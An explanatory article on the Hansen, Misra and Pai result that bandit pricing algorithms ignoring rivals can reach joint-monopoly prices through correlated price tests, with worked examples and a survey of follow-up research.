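# How pricing algorithms that ignore rivals can reach monopoly prices: the result of Hansen, Misra and Pai

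## Price competition, price-testing algorithms and what was known before 2021

Algorithmic collusion loosely means that competing sellers' pricing software arrives at high prices that nobody agreed on. The best-known examples involve programs that track each other's prices. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, described two sellers that each use a standard learning algorithm to test prices as if no competitor existed. When demand is not very noisy, both can end up charging the price that a single owner of the two firms would charge.

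### Two sellers and two benchmark prices

Take two sellers with similar but not identical products and, to keep the arithmetic short, no costs. A seller that charges p while its rival charges q sells

d = α − βp + γq

units per period. Here α sets the size of the market, β is the number of units a seller loses when it raises its own price by one, and γ is the number it gains when the rival does so. Customers respond more to a seller's own price than to the rival's, so β is larger than γ.

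The seller's profit is p(α − βp + γq). For a given rival price q, profit peaks where α − 2βp + γq = 0, so the best reply is p = (α + γq)/(2β). If both sellers reply in this way, symmetry makes p equal to q, and the equation gives

Nash price = α/(2β − γ).

At the Nash price neither seller can gain by changing its own price alone. It serves as the benchmark for competition, and any price above it is supracompetitive. A single owner of both products would go higher, because some of the customers that a price rise drives away from one product move to the other. At a common price p each product sells α − (β − γ)p units, and the combined profit peaks at

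joint-monopoly price = α/(2(β − γ)).

Hansen and colleagues set α = 0.48, β = 0.9 and γ = 0.6 in their main simulations. The Nash price is then 0.48/1.2 = 0.40, and the joint-monopoly price is 0.48/0.6 = 0.80. Suppose these are the only two prices on offer. A seller's own profit per period is:

| | Rival charges 0.40 | Rival charges 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 0.40 | 0.144 | 0.240 |
| Seller charges 0.80 | 0 | 0.192 |

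A seller earns more by charging 0.40 than 0.80, whatever the rival does. If the rival charges 0.80, the seller earns 0.24 instead of 0.192, and if the rival charges 0.40, the seller earns 0.144 instead of nothing. So both sellers have reason to charge 0.40, and each then earns 0.144, although each would earn 0.192 if both charged 0.80. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Allowing only two prices exaggerates the price cut a little, since a seller free to pick any price against a rival at 0.80 would charge about 0.53 and earn 0.256. But private and joint interest conflict in the same way, and the 2021 theorem concerns a two-price game of exactly this kind.

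### Finding a price by trial

Real sellers do not know α, β and γ. They charge a price for a while, perhaps 15 minutes or 100 customers, and observe a profit that depends partly on chance. They do not see what other prices would have earned. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one option and records only that option's payoff. It has to divide its choices between exploration, which means trying options it has little data on, and exploitation, which means picking the option with the best results so far. Exploration loses money if the options turn out to be bad, and exploitation does if the past results are misleading.

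A simple rule, epsilon-greedy, settles the matter by lottery. In a small fixed share of periods it picks an option at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the best average so far. The UCB (upper confidence bound) family, which Hansen and colleagues study, uses a calculation instead. For each price the algorithm keeps the average profit to date and the number n of periods in which it has charged that price. In period t it computes for each price

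index = average profit + √(2 ln t / n)

and charges the price with the highest index. An untried price has an infinite index, so every price gets one trial before any gets a second. The second term is a bonus for having a thin record. In period 100, a price with 90 earlier trials carries a bonus of about 0.32 and a price with ten trials one of about 0.96. Because ln t keeps rising, the bonus of a neglected price creeps upward until the algorithm tries it again, and each new trial cuts the bonus back. Apart from breaking ties, the rule involves no chance at all: two copies with identical records will charge identical prices.

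UCB works very well for a seller that is a monopolist. Performance is usually measured by regret, the profit a seller loses compared with the best choice. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the expected number of times the algorithm picks an option whose mean payoff is Δ below the best is at most 8 ln t / Δ² plus a small constant. Regret therefore grows only with the logarithm of time, whereas epsilon-greedy with a fixed share of random picks keeps losing a constant amount per period. If one owner sets a common price of either 0.40 or 0.80 for both products, the profit gap is 0.192 − 0.144 = 0.048 per product, so the expected number of periods at the wrong price is at most about 50,000 out of 2 million, or 2.5%. Auer and colleagues also proposed a tuned version that accounts for the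 variability of payoffs. They could not prove a bound for it, but it did better in nearly all their experiments, and Hansen and colleagues use it in their main simulations.

The proof requires each option's mean payoff to stay the same over time, whatever has happened before. This holds for a monopolist with stable demand but not for a seller whose rival is also learning, because the seller's mean profit from charging 0.80 depends on how often the rival charges 0.80 too.

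### Why sellers leave their rivals out

An algorithm of this kind models profit as a function of the seller's own price plus random noise, although profit also depends on the rival's price. Statisticians call a model misspecified when it omits a relevant variable, and here the algorithm treats the effects of the rival's price as noise. This is true whether the seller cannot see the rival's price or sees it and ignores it. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, call such a seller oblivious, and call a seller informed if its demand model includes the rivals' prices.

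Sellers can have ordinary reasons to ignore rivals' prices. Wu and Zeevi point out that these prices may be expensive or impossible to collect, and that learning from one's own prices and sales is simpler. In their linear model with ten sellers, an informed seller must estimate eleven coefficients, while an oblivious one estimates only two. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, likewise cite firms' limited view of competitors' current prices and the statistical and computational appeal of a small model.

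It is harder to say how common the practice is. Hansen and colleagues cite an estimate from a 2016 study of Amazon best-sellers by Chen, Mislove and Wilson that only 2.4% of sellers used algorithms that consider competitors' prices. The other 97.6% did not necessarily use price-testing algorithms that ignore rivals, since that group also includes sellers who set prices by hand or leave them unchanged for months.

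A seller that ignores its rival's price can still learn the right price if the rival's price is unrelated to its own. In the payoff table, if the rival charges 0.80 in the same share of periods whether the seller charges 0.80 or 0.40, then 0.40 earns the seller at least 0.048 more on average than 0.80, whatever that share is. The oblivious seller correctly learns to charge 0.40. But if the rival happens to charge the high price whenever the seller does, and the low price whenever the seller does, the seller records a profit of 0.192 at the high price and 0.144 at the low one, so the wrong price looks better. This is omitted-variable bias, the error in an estimated effect when a left-out cause moves together with the measured one.

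### Monopoly models in a market of two

Economists studied sellers who mistakenly believe they are monopolists well before pricing software became common, beginning with Alan Kirman in 1975. The closest predecessor of the 2021 result came from operations research. *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2015) started from a conjecture in the literature on revenue management, which deals with setting prices for things such as airline seats. The conjecture was that a monopoly model may account for competition without explicitly including it, because its data come from a competitive market.

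Two sellers play the same pricing game repeatedly. Before each round, each seller fits a straight-line demand curve, d = a − bp, to its own past prices and sales, then charges a/(2b), the price that would be best if the curve were right. In the online appendix to *Algorithmic Collusion*, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020) sort the results into three cases by what the sellers know at the start. The demand model above is enough to show why the results differ.

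Suppose first that each seller knows the true slope β and estimates only the intercept. The estimate includes the rival's average effect on sales, so it equals α + γq̄, where q̄ is the rival's average past price. The seller then charges (α + γq̄)/(2β), which is the best reply to q̄. Prices converge to the Nash price, as conjectured.

If instead each seller knows the true intercept α and estimates only the slope, the slope estimate absorbs the rival's entire effect on sales. When the two prices are equal, sales are α − (β − γ)p, so each seller ends up estimating a slope of β − γ and charging α/(2(β − γ)), the joint-monopoly price. In the numerical example, the sellers estimate a slope of 0.3 when the true slope is 0.9, so they treat customers as a third as price-sensitive as those customers really are.

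When neither number is known, almost any outcome is possible, depending on where prices start. Suppose both sellers charge 0.60 and have fitted the curve d = 0.60 − 0.50p. On that curve, 0.60 is the best price and predicted sales are 0.30. Actual sales when both charge 0.60 are 0.48 − 0.54 + 0.36 = 0.30, so the forecast is correct and neither seller has a reason to change its price. Sellers can also get stuck below the Nash price. If both charge 0.30 and have fitted d = 0.78 − 1.30p, their forecast of 0.39 is correct every time, so they stay at 0.30 and earn less than they would under competition.

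Cooper and colleagues thus showed that sellers with a wrong model can do better than they would at the Nash price, but not that they will. As Baek and colleagues explain, the proof for the third case starts from each target price and constructs a short early history after which prices freeze there. It therefore identifies prices that can last, but not which of them a market would reach from an ordinary start. Wu and Zeevi add that the sellers in this model never test prices on purpose, although a seller in a noisy market needs such tests to estimate demand well. Hansen and colleagues object that the three cases depend on what sellers know about their demand curves, which no outsider can check. Their own result depends on the noisiness of demand, which can at least in principle be measured.

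### Algorithms that punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) brought algorithmic collusion to wide attention with *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They simulated sellers that see each other's prices and set their own using Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with an estimate of long-run profit for every combination of situation and action. In their baseline, the situation is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous period, so 15 possible prices give 225 situations and 3,375 table entries. The algorithm starts by choosing prices at random, updates one entry per period, and gradually shifts towards the price with the highest estimate.

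Nearly all runs settled on high prices. On a scale where the Nash profit is 0% and the full-monopoly profit is 100%, the sellers' profits were between 70% and 90%, depending on how fast the algorithms learned and how much they explored. To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period and then let both carry on. The other algorithm then cut its price too, and prices climbed back to the old level, in most cases within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the price-cutter earned less than if it had kept its price. When the researchers removed the algorithms' memory of past prices, so that they could not respond to a price cut, profits fell nearly to the competitive level.

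With mid-range settings, the algorithms took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about 24 years at one price change every 15 minutes. Prices began to rise much earlier, but the authors treat the time scale as an open issue.

They study what happens after a price cut because of how economists define collusion. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, defines it as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the supracompetitive outcome and punish it for departing. High prices alone do not qualify, because a government price floor would also produce them. In the payoff table, such a strategy could be to charge 0.80 as long as both sellers have always done so, and 0.40 forever once either has charged anything else. If both sellers follow it, undercutting raises a seller's profit by 0.048 for one period (0.24 instead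 of 0.192) and lowers it by 0.048 in every later period (0.144 instead of 0.192). A seller who values next period's profit at more than half of today's will therefore keep charging 0.80. Legally, it also matters how the firms came to adopt such strategies.

The Q-learning sellers collude by Harrington's definition, but sellers who leave their rivals out of the model do not, because they cannot punish a price cut they ignore. Calvano and colleagues describe the high prices in Cooper and colleagues' model as "collusion by mistake". They doubt that such mistakes matter much for antitrust, because they expect firms to soon drop an algorithm that grossly fails to optimize. This assumes that the firm can see the failure, but a seller whose records show earnings of 0.192 at the high price and 0.144 at the low one has no sign that it could earn 0.24 by undercutting.

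## Hansen, Misra and Pai's case: price tests that fall into step

A seller that ignores its rival draws the wrong lesson only if their prices move together. Hansen and colleagues asked whether prices can come to move together when two sellers share only the algorithm they use and the times at which they change prices. They found in simulations that this can happen, then proved it for a simpler version of the market.

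### Prices in the simulated market

In Hansen and colleagues' main simulation, two sellers face the demand curve from the numerical example, where the Nash price is 0.40 and the joint-monopoly price is 0.80. They choose among 91 prices, from 0.10 to 1.00 in steps of one cent. Each runs its own copy of the tuned UCB algorithm, whose exploration bonus for a price is √(v ln t / n), where v is a cautious estimate of how much profit varies at that price, capped at 1/4. A price with steady profits therefore gets fewer repeat trials than one with erratic profits. The algorithm also permanently drops a price once an optimistic estimate of its profit falls below a pessimistic estimate for some other price.

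Each run lasts 2 million periods, or 57 years at one price every 15 minutes, and the researchers look at the last 1,000 periods. They did 500 runs at each of seven noise levels. The noise is a random amount between −1/SNR and +1/SNR added to each period's profit, where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is how much a price test reveals about profit compared with the random variation in profit. At an SNR of 10, the noise is at most 0.1 in either direction, and at an SNR of 1/10 it can reach 10. No seller in this market can expect to earn more than 0.324 per period, so a seller learns almost nothing from a single test at the noisiest setting.

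For comparison, the researchers also let a single owner of both products use the algorithm.

| SNR | Median price, two sellers | Median price, single owner | Runs in which the two sellers' prices are within one cent | Sellers' profit as a share of the best-reply profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 3% | 95% |
| 1/5 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 4% | 96% |
| 1/2.5 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 7% | 96% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 25% | 89% |
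| 2.5 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 54% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 64% | 81% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 69% | 81% |

With heavy noise the two sellers end up near the Nash price, and with little noise near the joint-monopoly price. Hansen and colleagues report that the prices at each end are statistically indistinguishable from these benchmarks, though the medians are a few cents off. In the noisiest markets, a likely reason is unfinished learning, since even the single owner, who has no rival to misjudge, reaches only 0.66 at an SNR of 1/10. High prices do not require very calm markets. At an SNR of 1, the noise can be three times the largest possible profit, yet the median price is 0.64.

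As the noise falls, the two sellers' prices also become more alike. Two prices picked at random from the 91 would be within a cent of each other in at most about 3% of cases. The sellers' prices are that close in about 3% of cases in the noisiest market and 69% in the calmest.

The last column compares each seller's profit with the most it could have earned against the prices its rival charged. If both sellers charge 0.75, each earns 0.191. A seller that cut its price to about 0.52 while its rival stayed at 0.75 would earn 0.240. The high prices are therefore not an equilibrium, since either seller could gain about a quarter by undercutting. But when both charge 0.75, each still earns a third more than the 0.144 it would earn at the Nash price.

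### How matching prices distort a seller's estimates

The online appendix explains the error with a seller that fits a straight-line demand curve to its own prices and sales. Let r be the average rise in the rival's price that accompanies a rise of one unit in the seller's own price. When the seller raises its price by one unit, it loses β units of sales but regains γr of them because the rival's price also rises. The seller cannot tell the two effects apart, so it estimates a slope of β − γr.

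If the two prices always move together, r is 1, and the seller estimates the slope at 0.3 and charges the joint-monopoly price of 0.80, like Cooper and colleagues' sellers who know only the intercept. If the two prices are unrelated, r is 0 and the seller correctly estimates the slope at 0.9. Prices then settle at 0.40, as they do for sellers who know the slope from the start.

Baek and colleagues derive a general formula that also covers the cases in between. For two sellers in the same position, it implies a steady price of

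α/(2β − γ(1 + r)),

where r is now the correlation between their prices. A correlation of 0.5 gives a price of only 0.53, and one of 0.9 gives 0.73, so most of the increase comes when the prices are nearly in lockstep. Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, give this bias an economic reading. They study sellers that keep testing small changes around their current prices. Where the tests are correlated and rivals' prices go unseen, each seller ends up pricing as if it expected its rivals to follow its price changes. Where the tests are independent, prices return to the Nash level.

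The abstract of the 2021 paper can mislead here because it says that sellers "overestimate" their customers' price sensitivity, and a seller who did so would charge too little. In the derivation, the seller estimates a sensitivity of 0.3 when the true value is 0.9. The online appendix suggests that the word comes from writing the effect of price on sales with its sign, so that the true value is −0.9 and the estimate is −0.3, which is a higher number but a weaker effect. In their survey of the field, *Collusive Outcomes via Pricing Algorithms* (2021), Hansen, Misra and Pai write clearly that firms come to believe markets are less sensitive to prices than they are.

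A UCB seller does not fit a demand curve, but the same bias enters its average profits. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, work out how closely two sellers' choices must match for the high price to look better. Take the two-price example. Let h be the share of a seller's high-price periods in which the rival also charges the high price, and l the share of its low-price periods in which the rival also charges the low one. The seller's records then show

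average profit at 0.80 = 0.192h

average profit at 0.40 = 0.24 − 0.096l

and the high price looks better if 2h + l is greater than 2.5. If the rival's choices are unrelated to the seller's own, l equals 1 − h and the sum is 1 + h, which can never exceed 2. Douglas and colleagues prove that this holds in every prisoner's dilemma: without a positive correlation between the sellers' choices, the high price never looks better. In the example, if h and l are equal, the rival has to match the seller's price in more than five periods out of six.

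### Two tests of the explanation

Hansen and colleagues tested whether correlated experimentation, in which different sellers' price tests tend to move up and down together, causes the high prices. They tried removing the correlation, which should lower prices if it is the cause, and imposing it, which should raise them.

To remove the correlation between the sellers' price tests, Hansen, Misra and Pai gave both sellers an epsilon-greedy algorithm that picks a random price 1% of the time. The median price was 0.42 in the noisiest market and 0.41 in all the others. These sellers ignored their rivals just as the UCB sellers did, so a misspecified model is not enough to produce high prices.

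Douglas and colleagues prove that this outcome is inevitable in the long run when there are two prices. Suppose both sellers currently prefer 0.80. Each seller tries 0.40 at random, independently of the rival's trials, so the rival is nearly always charging 0.80. The seller earns almost 0.24 in these trials, compared with about 0.19 at the high price, and eventually switches. Once both sellers prefer 0.40, a seller who tries 0.80 nearly always faces a rival charging 0.40 and earns nothing, so neither goes back. In the experiments in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), identical UCB sellers also reached high prices, while epsilon-greedy sellers reached Nash prices.

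To impose the correlation, Hansen and colleagues had one seller use UCB and the other copy its price in real time. The median price rose from 0.65 in the noisiest market to 0.80 in the least noisy, and at every noise level it was within two cents of the price a single owner charged.

The price-matching test is the weaker of the two pieces of evidence. If a rival copies a seller's every price, the seller effectively sets both prices, so its monopoly model is correct and 0.80 is its best choice. The test confirms how perfect correlation affects prices, but it cannot show that independent algorithms would produce that correlation. The demand-curve argument has the same gap, and the online appendix labels the argument "almost correct intuition" because it takes the correlation as given.

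### Where the correlation comes from

Theorem 1 of the 2021 paper fills this gap for two sellers that both use the basic UCB algorithm, choose between two prices and face demand without noise. From the third period onward, their prices always match, and the share of periods in which they charge the low price shrinks to zero over time.

In the proof, each seller tries each price once during the first two periods, in random order. The sellers may choose the same order, so that both charge 0.80 in one period and 0.40 in the other, or they may choose opposite orders.

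With the matched start, each seller's record after two periods shows a profit of 0.192 from one trial of the high price and 0.144 from one trial of the low price. The records are identical and the two prices are not tied, so both sellers must charge the same price in period 3. Because demand has no noise, they also earn the same profit, so their records stay identical. The same reasoning applies to every later period. The sellers act alike because they make the same calculation with the same numbers, not because they react to each other.

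It remains to show which price they settle on. Since the sellers always move together, the high price always earns 0.192 and the low price always earns 0.144. The low price wins only when its exploration bonus exceeds the high price's bonus by more than the difference of 0.048. If the sellers have already charged the low price n times, this requires at the very least that

√(2 ln t / n) > 0.048,

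which means that n must be below 2 ln t / 0.048², or about 868 ln t. The logarithm grows far more slowly than t itself, so the low price takes up a smaller and smaller share of the periods. Each time the sellers do try it, its bonus shrinks and they go straight back to the high price once that price is well ahead in trials.

How long this takes can be worked out by finding the point at which the two indices are equal:

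| Periods so far | Periods at the low price | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 45 | 45% |
| 10,000 | about 2,000 | 20% |
| 100,000 | about 5,700 | 6% |
| 2 million | about 10,800 | 0.5% |

At first the bonuses are so large that the sellers use both prices almost equally. Over the first 10,000 periods, which take 15 weeks if they set a price every 15 minutes, they charge the high price four times as often as the low one.

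The sellers thus test the low price thousands of times, but always in the same periods, so their records never include the 0.24 that a seller would earn by undercutting. More tests of this kind only give each seller a more precise estimate of what it earns when all of them charge the low price, rather than when it alone does.

In a mismatched start, each seller does see that profit once. It earns nothing when it charges 0.80 against a rival at 0.40, and 0.24 when it charges 0.40 against a rival at 0.80. Both sellers then have good evidence for the low price. But their records are again identical, so they begin to charge the same price as each other, and from then on the low price earns only 0.144 while the high price earns 0.192.

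In period 3 both charge the low price, and its average falls from 0.24 to 0.192. In period 4 the exploration bonus makes both try the high price, and its average rises from 0 to 0.096. They go on alternating. After k trials of each price, the averages are

high price: 0.192 − 0.192/k

low price: 0.144 + 0.096/k

so the high price is ahead once each has had seven trials, after only 14 periods. The first two observations, which were the only informative ones about undercutting, fade into the averages, and the rest of the proof runs as before. (With these particular payoffs the two prices tie exactly after 12 periods. The proof does not deal with such ties, and the sellers stay in step only if both break the tie in the same way.)

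Very little of this depends on the UCB formula. Hansen and colleagues note that the argument should carry over to other algorithms that rank prices by a fixed function of average profit and number of trials. Douglas and colleagues later proved more broadly that two sellers with the same deterministic bandit algorithm always come to rate the high price as better, provided the algorithm keeps testing both prices. The sellers must share the algorithm because the proof shows that identical records lead to identical choices.

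### What noise does

Once demand is noisy, two sellers that charge the same price no longer record the same profit. Their average profits differ from the first period on, so their indices cross at different times, and one seller may test the low price while the other stays high. Such a solo test earns 0.24 on average and counts in favour of undercutting.

Hansen and colleagues explain informally what happens when the noise is heavy. The sellers' early price tests stay nearly independent for a long time. A seller earns more at the low price when its rival's price is unrelated to its own, and both sellers learn this. They come to charge the low price most of the time, and their average earnings at that price settle near 0.144. To get back to high prices, they would have to try 0.80 together, but their records of that price differ by chance, so they usually try it at different times. A seller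 that charges 0.80 alone earns nothing, so average earnings at the high price fall towards zero and low prices sustain themselves, much as high prices do when there is little noise.

The online appendix reports simulations in which the noise changes over time. When the SNR starts at 1/2.5 and the noise then shrinks, the median price is 0.74, compared with 0.48 under constant noise. When the SNR starts around 10 and the noise then grows, the median price is 0.53, compared with 0.75 under constant noise. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the early tests are decisive because the sellers have little data at that point. The simulation with growing noise fits this conclusion less well, since low noise at the start did not secure high prices in the long run.

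No theorem in the 2021 paper covers noisy demand. In the main simulation, the shift away from competitive prices comes between a signal-to-noise ratio of 1/2.5 and 1, but that simulation used one demand curve, one set of prices and one length of run. Hansen and colleagues left open how much noise makes competitive prices likely.

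## Do the high prices survive outside the original model?

Later papers mostly accept that sellers who ignore their rivals can misjudge demand when their price tests move together. They disagree about how often the tests would move together if sellers used different algorithms, tested prices in other ways or could watch their rivals.

### Identical and different algorithms

Hansen and colleagues varied their main simulation in four ways. They ran it for 10 million periods instead of 2 million, and they replaced tuned UCB with basic UCB, also for 10 million periods. They also tried the Gittins index, a Bayesian rule that values each price by its expected profit plus what the seller could learn by charging it, and logit demand, in which each customer buys one of the two products or neither, with probabilities that depend on the prices. In all four variations, the Nash price is 0.40 and the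 joint-monopoly price is 0.80.

| Median price of two sellers | SNR 1/10 | SNR 1/2.5 | SNR 1 | SNR 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Tuned UCB, 10 million periods | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Basic UCB, 10 million periods | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Gittins index, 200,000 periods | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Logit demand, 2 million periods | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

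Prices are high in every row when there is little noise, and they do not fall with more time. But the noise level at which prices start to rise varies widely. At an SNR of 1, the Gittins sellers are still near the Nash price, while the sellers facing logit demand are close to the joint-monopoly price. Predicting a market's prices would therefore require knowing the algorithm and the shape of demand as well as the noise level.

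All five rows pair a seller with an exact copy of itself. Douglas and colleagues studied three kinds of algorithm in such pairs. Deterministic algorithms always reach high prices in a two-price game without noise. Algorithms that keep making random picks never do in the long run, and those whose random picks die out over time sometimes do, depending on chance.

For example, suppose that in the two-price example each seller tries each price n times in random order, then keeps the one with the higher average profit. For small n, both sellers keep the high price only if their random orders match exactly. The chance of this is 1/2 when n is 1, 1/6 when n is 2, 1/20 when n is 3 and 1/252 when n is 5.

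Random testing thus protects competition, but Douglas and colleagues point out that permanent randomness is a poor choice for a single seller. A firm that picks its software by how well it performs for a monopolist would end up with a kind that can produce high prices. Two UCB sellers may also still end up at high prices if they differ slightly, such as in how they break ties.

Larger differences between the algorithms matter more. In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, Martin Bichler, Julius Durmann and Matthias Oberlechner paired four algorithms with themselves and with each other. Besides tuned UCB and epsilon-greedy, they used Thompson sampling, which picks each price with its estimated probability of being the best one, and Exp3, which picks at random but favours prices that have done well. They tested every pair in five markets, two of them with the 2021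 demand values (one with equal and one with unequal costs), and ran each experiment ten times for 250,000 periods. Only UCB against UCB led to clearly high prices. Mixed pairs ended close to the Nash price, with UCB against epsilon-greedy slightly above it. Even with two UCB sellers, prices varied too much from run to run to predict, and the effect was much weaker with more than three sellers.

Bichler and colleagues also proved that a class of algorithms they call mean-based leads to competitive prices. A mean-based algorithm compares what each price would have earned on average over all past periods, including those in which the seller charged something else. It almost never picks a price whose average is clearly lower than another's. This removes the source of the error in the 2021 model, where a UCB seller averages each price's earnings only over the periods in which it charged that price.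 Over all periods, 0.40 would have earned more than 0.80 whatever the rival did, so a mean-based seller gives up the higher price.

With many prices, the same argument works in rounds. In the 2021 market, the best reply to any rival price between 0.10 and 1.00 lies between 0.30 and 0.60, so mean-based sellers abandon all prices outside that range. The best replies to the remaining prices lie between 0.37 and 0.47, and in the next round between 0.39 and 0.42. In the end only the Nash price or its neighbours on the price list remain. The theorem also holds when profits are noisy and sellers enter the market at different times.

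A seller can't observe what its other prices would have earned, but Exp3 can estimate this by using the probability with which it picked each price and giving more weight to profits from prices it rarely picks. Bichler and colleagues consider the mean-based versions of Exp3 too slow for practical use, and in the paired experiments they used a faster version that the theorem does not cover.

How reassuring these findings are depends on how often competitors use the same software. Bichler and colleagues cite a count of 185 pricing algorithms offered by more than 130 companies in 2021. That suggests variety, but the count doesn't measure how many sellers use each product or how many products are nearly identical.

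### Price tests that stop and price tests that continue

Baek and colleagues found that prices can start moving together even if the sellers' records differ and demand is noisy. Their sellers first charge independent random prices, which represent the pricing history a firm has before it installs the software. The sellers then stop testing and price like Cooper and colleagues' sellers, with each seller using a straight-line demand curve fitted to its entire record of its own prices and sales.

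High prices follow if the sellers' average starting prices are all above, or all below, their best replies to the others' average starting prices. In one of the paper's examples, the Nash price is 0.67, the joint-monopoly price is 1, and the best reply to a rival price q is 0.5 + 0.25q. Sellers that start around 0.80 and 0.90 meet the condition, since their best replies are about 0.73 and 0.70. So do sellers that start around 0.50 and 0.60, whose best replies are about 0.65 and 0.63. If one starts at 0.50 and the other at 0.90, the first is below its best reply and the second is above, so the theorem doesn't apply.

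When all sellers start with prices that are too low, they all raise them at the same time. Each loses few customers, because its rivals have raised their prices too, and concludes that it can charge even more. This pattern continues unless the sellers run further tests.

The lowest starting prices can therefore lead to the highest final prices. Baek and colleagues worked out the long-run price for sellers that start at the same average price with very little random variation. Sellers that start between the Nash price and the joint-monopoly price keep their starting price, while those that start below the Nash price rise to the joint-monopoly price. In simulations with noisy demand and a starting price of 0.66, just under the Nash price, about three quarters of runs ended near the joint-monopoly price and the rest near the Nash price. More random variation at the start brings final prices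 closer to the Nash level.

The condition on starting prices is not very hard to meet. If sellers' starting prices cluster within a randomly chosen band, the chance of meeting it in this example is at least 37.5% with two sellers and at least 43% with very many. Having many sellers therefore protects less against high prices here than it does when sellers use UCB.

Baek and colleagues also simulated the rental market of Greater Boston, allowing for differences among apartments and tenants and using demand estimates by Calder-Wang and Kim (2024). Rents quickly rose above the Nash level from a broad range of starting points. The effect was strongest when landlords began with similar rents on the same side of the Nash level. The researchers set costs so that Boston's observed rents equal the Nash level, so the simulation predicts what this pricing method would do in such a market but cannot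 test whether those rents are already too high.

The sellers that Light and Wang study never stop testing prices, and they reach the Nash price if their tests are independent. In each batch of tests, a seller tries small price changes around a base price, fits a demand curve to that batch alone, and then moves the base price towards the estimated optimum.

The two results are compatible because the variation in a seller's price record has a different source in each model. In Light and Wang's model, the base price is constant within a batch, so all the variation comes from the seller's own tests. Base prices gradually move in the same direction, but that movement never enters an estimate. In Baek and colleagues' model, this common movement soon becomes the main source of variation and stays in the records permanently.

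Wu and Zeevi study the cases in between, where sellers keep all their data and also keep testing prices. If the tests stay the same size, they eventually outweigh the common movement in prices, and prices reach the Nash level. Wu and Zeevi proved this only for tests that are large compared with the effect of rivals' prices, but prices also approached the Nash level in all 18 simulated markets that did not meet this condition. If the tests shrink over time, prices can settle at many different levels, depending on chance.

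| Independent price tests | Data behind each estimate | Long-run price |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after an initial phase | All | Above Nash if starting prices meet the condition |
| Continue but shrink | All | Depends on chance |
| Continue at the same size | All | Nash |
| Continue but shrink | Newest batch only | Nash |

UCB sellers do not fit into this table, because their tests never stop but are not independent either.

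Independence is also less certain in practice than in a model. Light and Wang name several things that could align sellers' tests without any contact between them:

- Platforms limit how often software can query and change prices, which pushes sellers towards batch updates at common clock times.
- Outside pricing services may update many clients' prices on one schedule. Repricing tools on Amazon often reset prices at night, when sales are low.
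- A shift in demand across the whole market can prompt many systems to start testing again at once.
- Platform-wide promotions such as Black Friday move many prices together.

Partial alignment has a moderate effect. Suppose each seller switches between two test prices, and the rival charges its higher price in 75% of the periods when the seller charges its own higher price, and in 25% of the other periods. This difference of 0.5 has the same effect as a correlation of 0.5, which gives a price of 0.53 in the 2021 market. Light and Wang also found that aligned tests can lower prices if sellers see some of their rivals. When small sellers watch one large seller but not each other, their estimates can err in the opposite direction, and prices can end up below the Nash level.

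### Whether it pays to ignore rivals

Hansen and colleagues remark that firms may jointly have an incentive to be "willfully misspecified", since sellers who ignore each other can earn more than at the Nash price. Wu and Zeevi asked whether a single seller has this incentive. In their simulated duopoly, each seller earns about 3.19 per period at the Nash price and about 3.91 at the joint-monopoly price.

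| | Seller's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both informed | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| Seller informed, rival oblivious | 3.19 | 3.09 |
| Both oblivious, small price tests | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Both oblivious, large price tests | 2.99 | 2.99 |

The oblivious sellers do worse because they keep testing at full strength. An informed seller can shrink its tests because it separates the effect of its rival's price from the effect of its own. On these numbers, a seller does better by including its rival's price in the model, whatever the rival does.

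An oblivious seller could save money by reducing its price tests, which makes high prices possible. When both sellers reduced their tests at the same rate, most simulated runs ended above the Nash price. When one seller reduced them much more slowly than the other, the runs clustered around the Nash price and near-monopoly prices disappeared. The seller that varies its price more collects data that mostly reflect its own tests, so it estimates its customers' price sensitivity correctly and finds the best reply. Its rival usually keeps losing money. Each seller therefore has a reason to test more than the other, which Wu and Zeevi expect to lead to constant testing and Nash prices. They regard high prices among oblivious sellers as "failures to learn" and think the symmetry these prices require is unlikely unless firms coordinate.

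The argument is less decisive for the UCB sellers of the 2021 paper. Wu and Zeevi compare informed sellers with oblivious ones who earn less than the Nash profit, but two UCB sellers at a price of 0.75 earn a third more than the Nash profit. A seller who switched to better software would gain by undercutting its rival, but only until the rival's price fell too.

The two-price example gives a rough idea of how long that takes. Suppose both sellers have charged 0.80 for N periods when one of them begins to charge 0.40. The rival now earns nothing at 0.80. Leaving exploration bonuses aside, it takes another N/3 periods for the rival's average profit at that price to fall from 0.192 to 0.144, the average it has recorded at the low price. Until then the undercutter earns 0.048 more per period than before, and afterwards it earns 0.048 less. After two years of high prices, it would gain for about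 eight months and lose that gain over the next eight. The bonuses shorten these times because they make the rival try the low price sooner. Even so, a firm that cares mainly about the coming year would have good reason to undercut, though one with a longer view might not.

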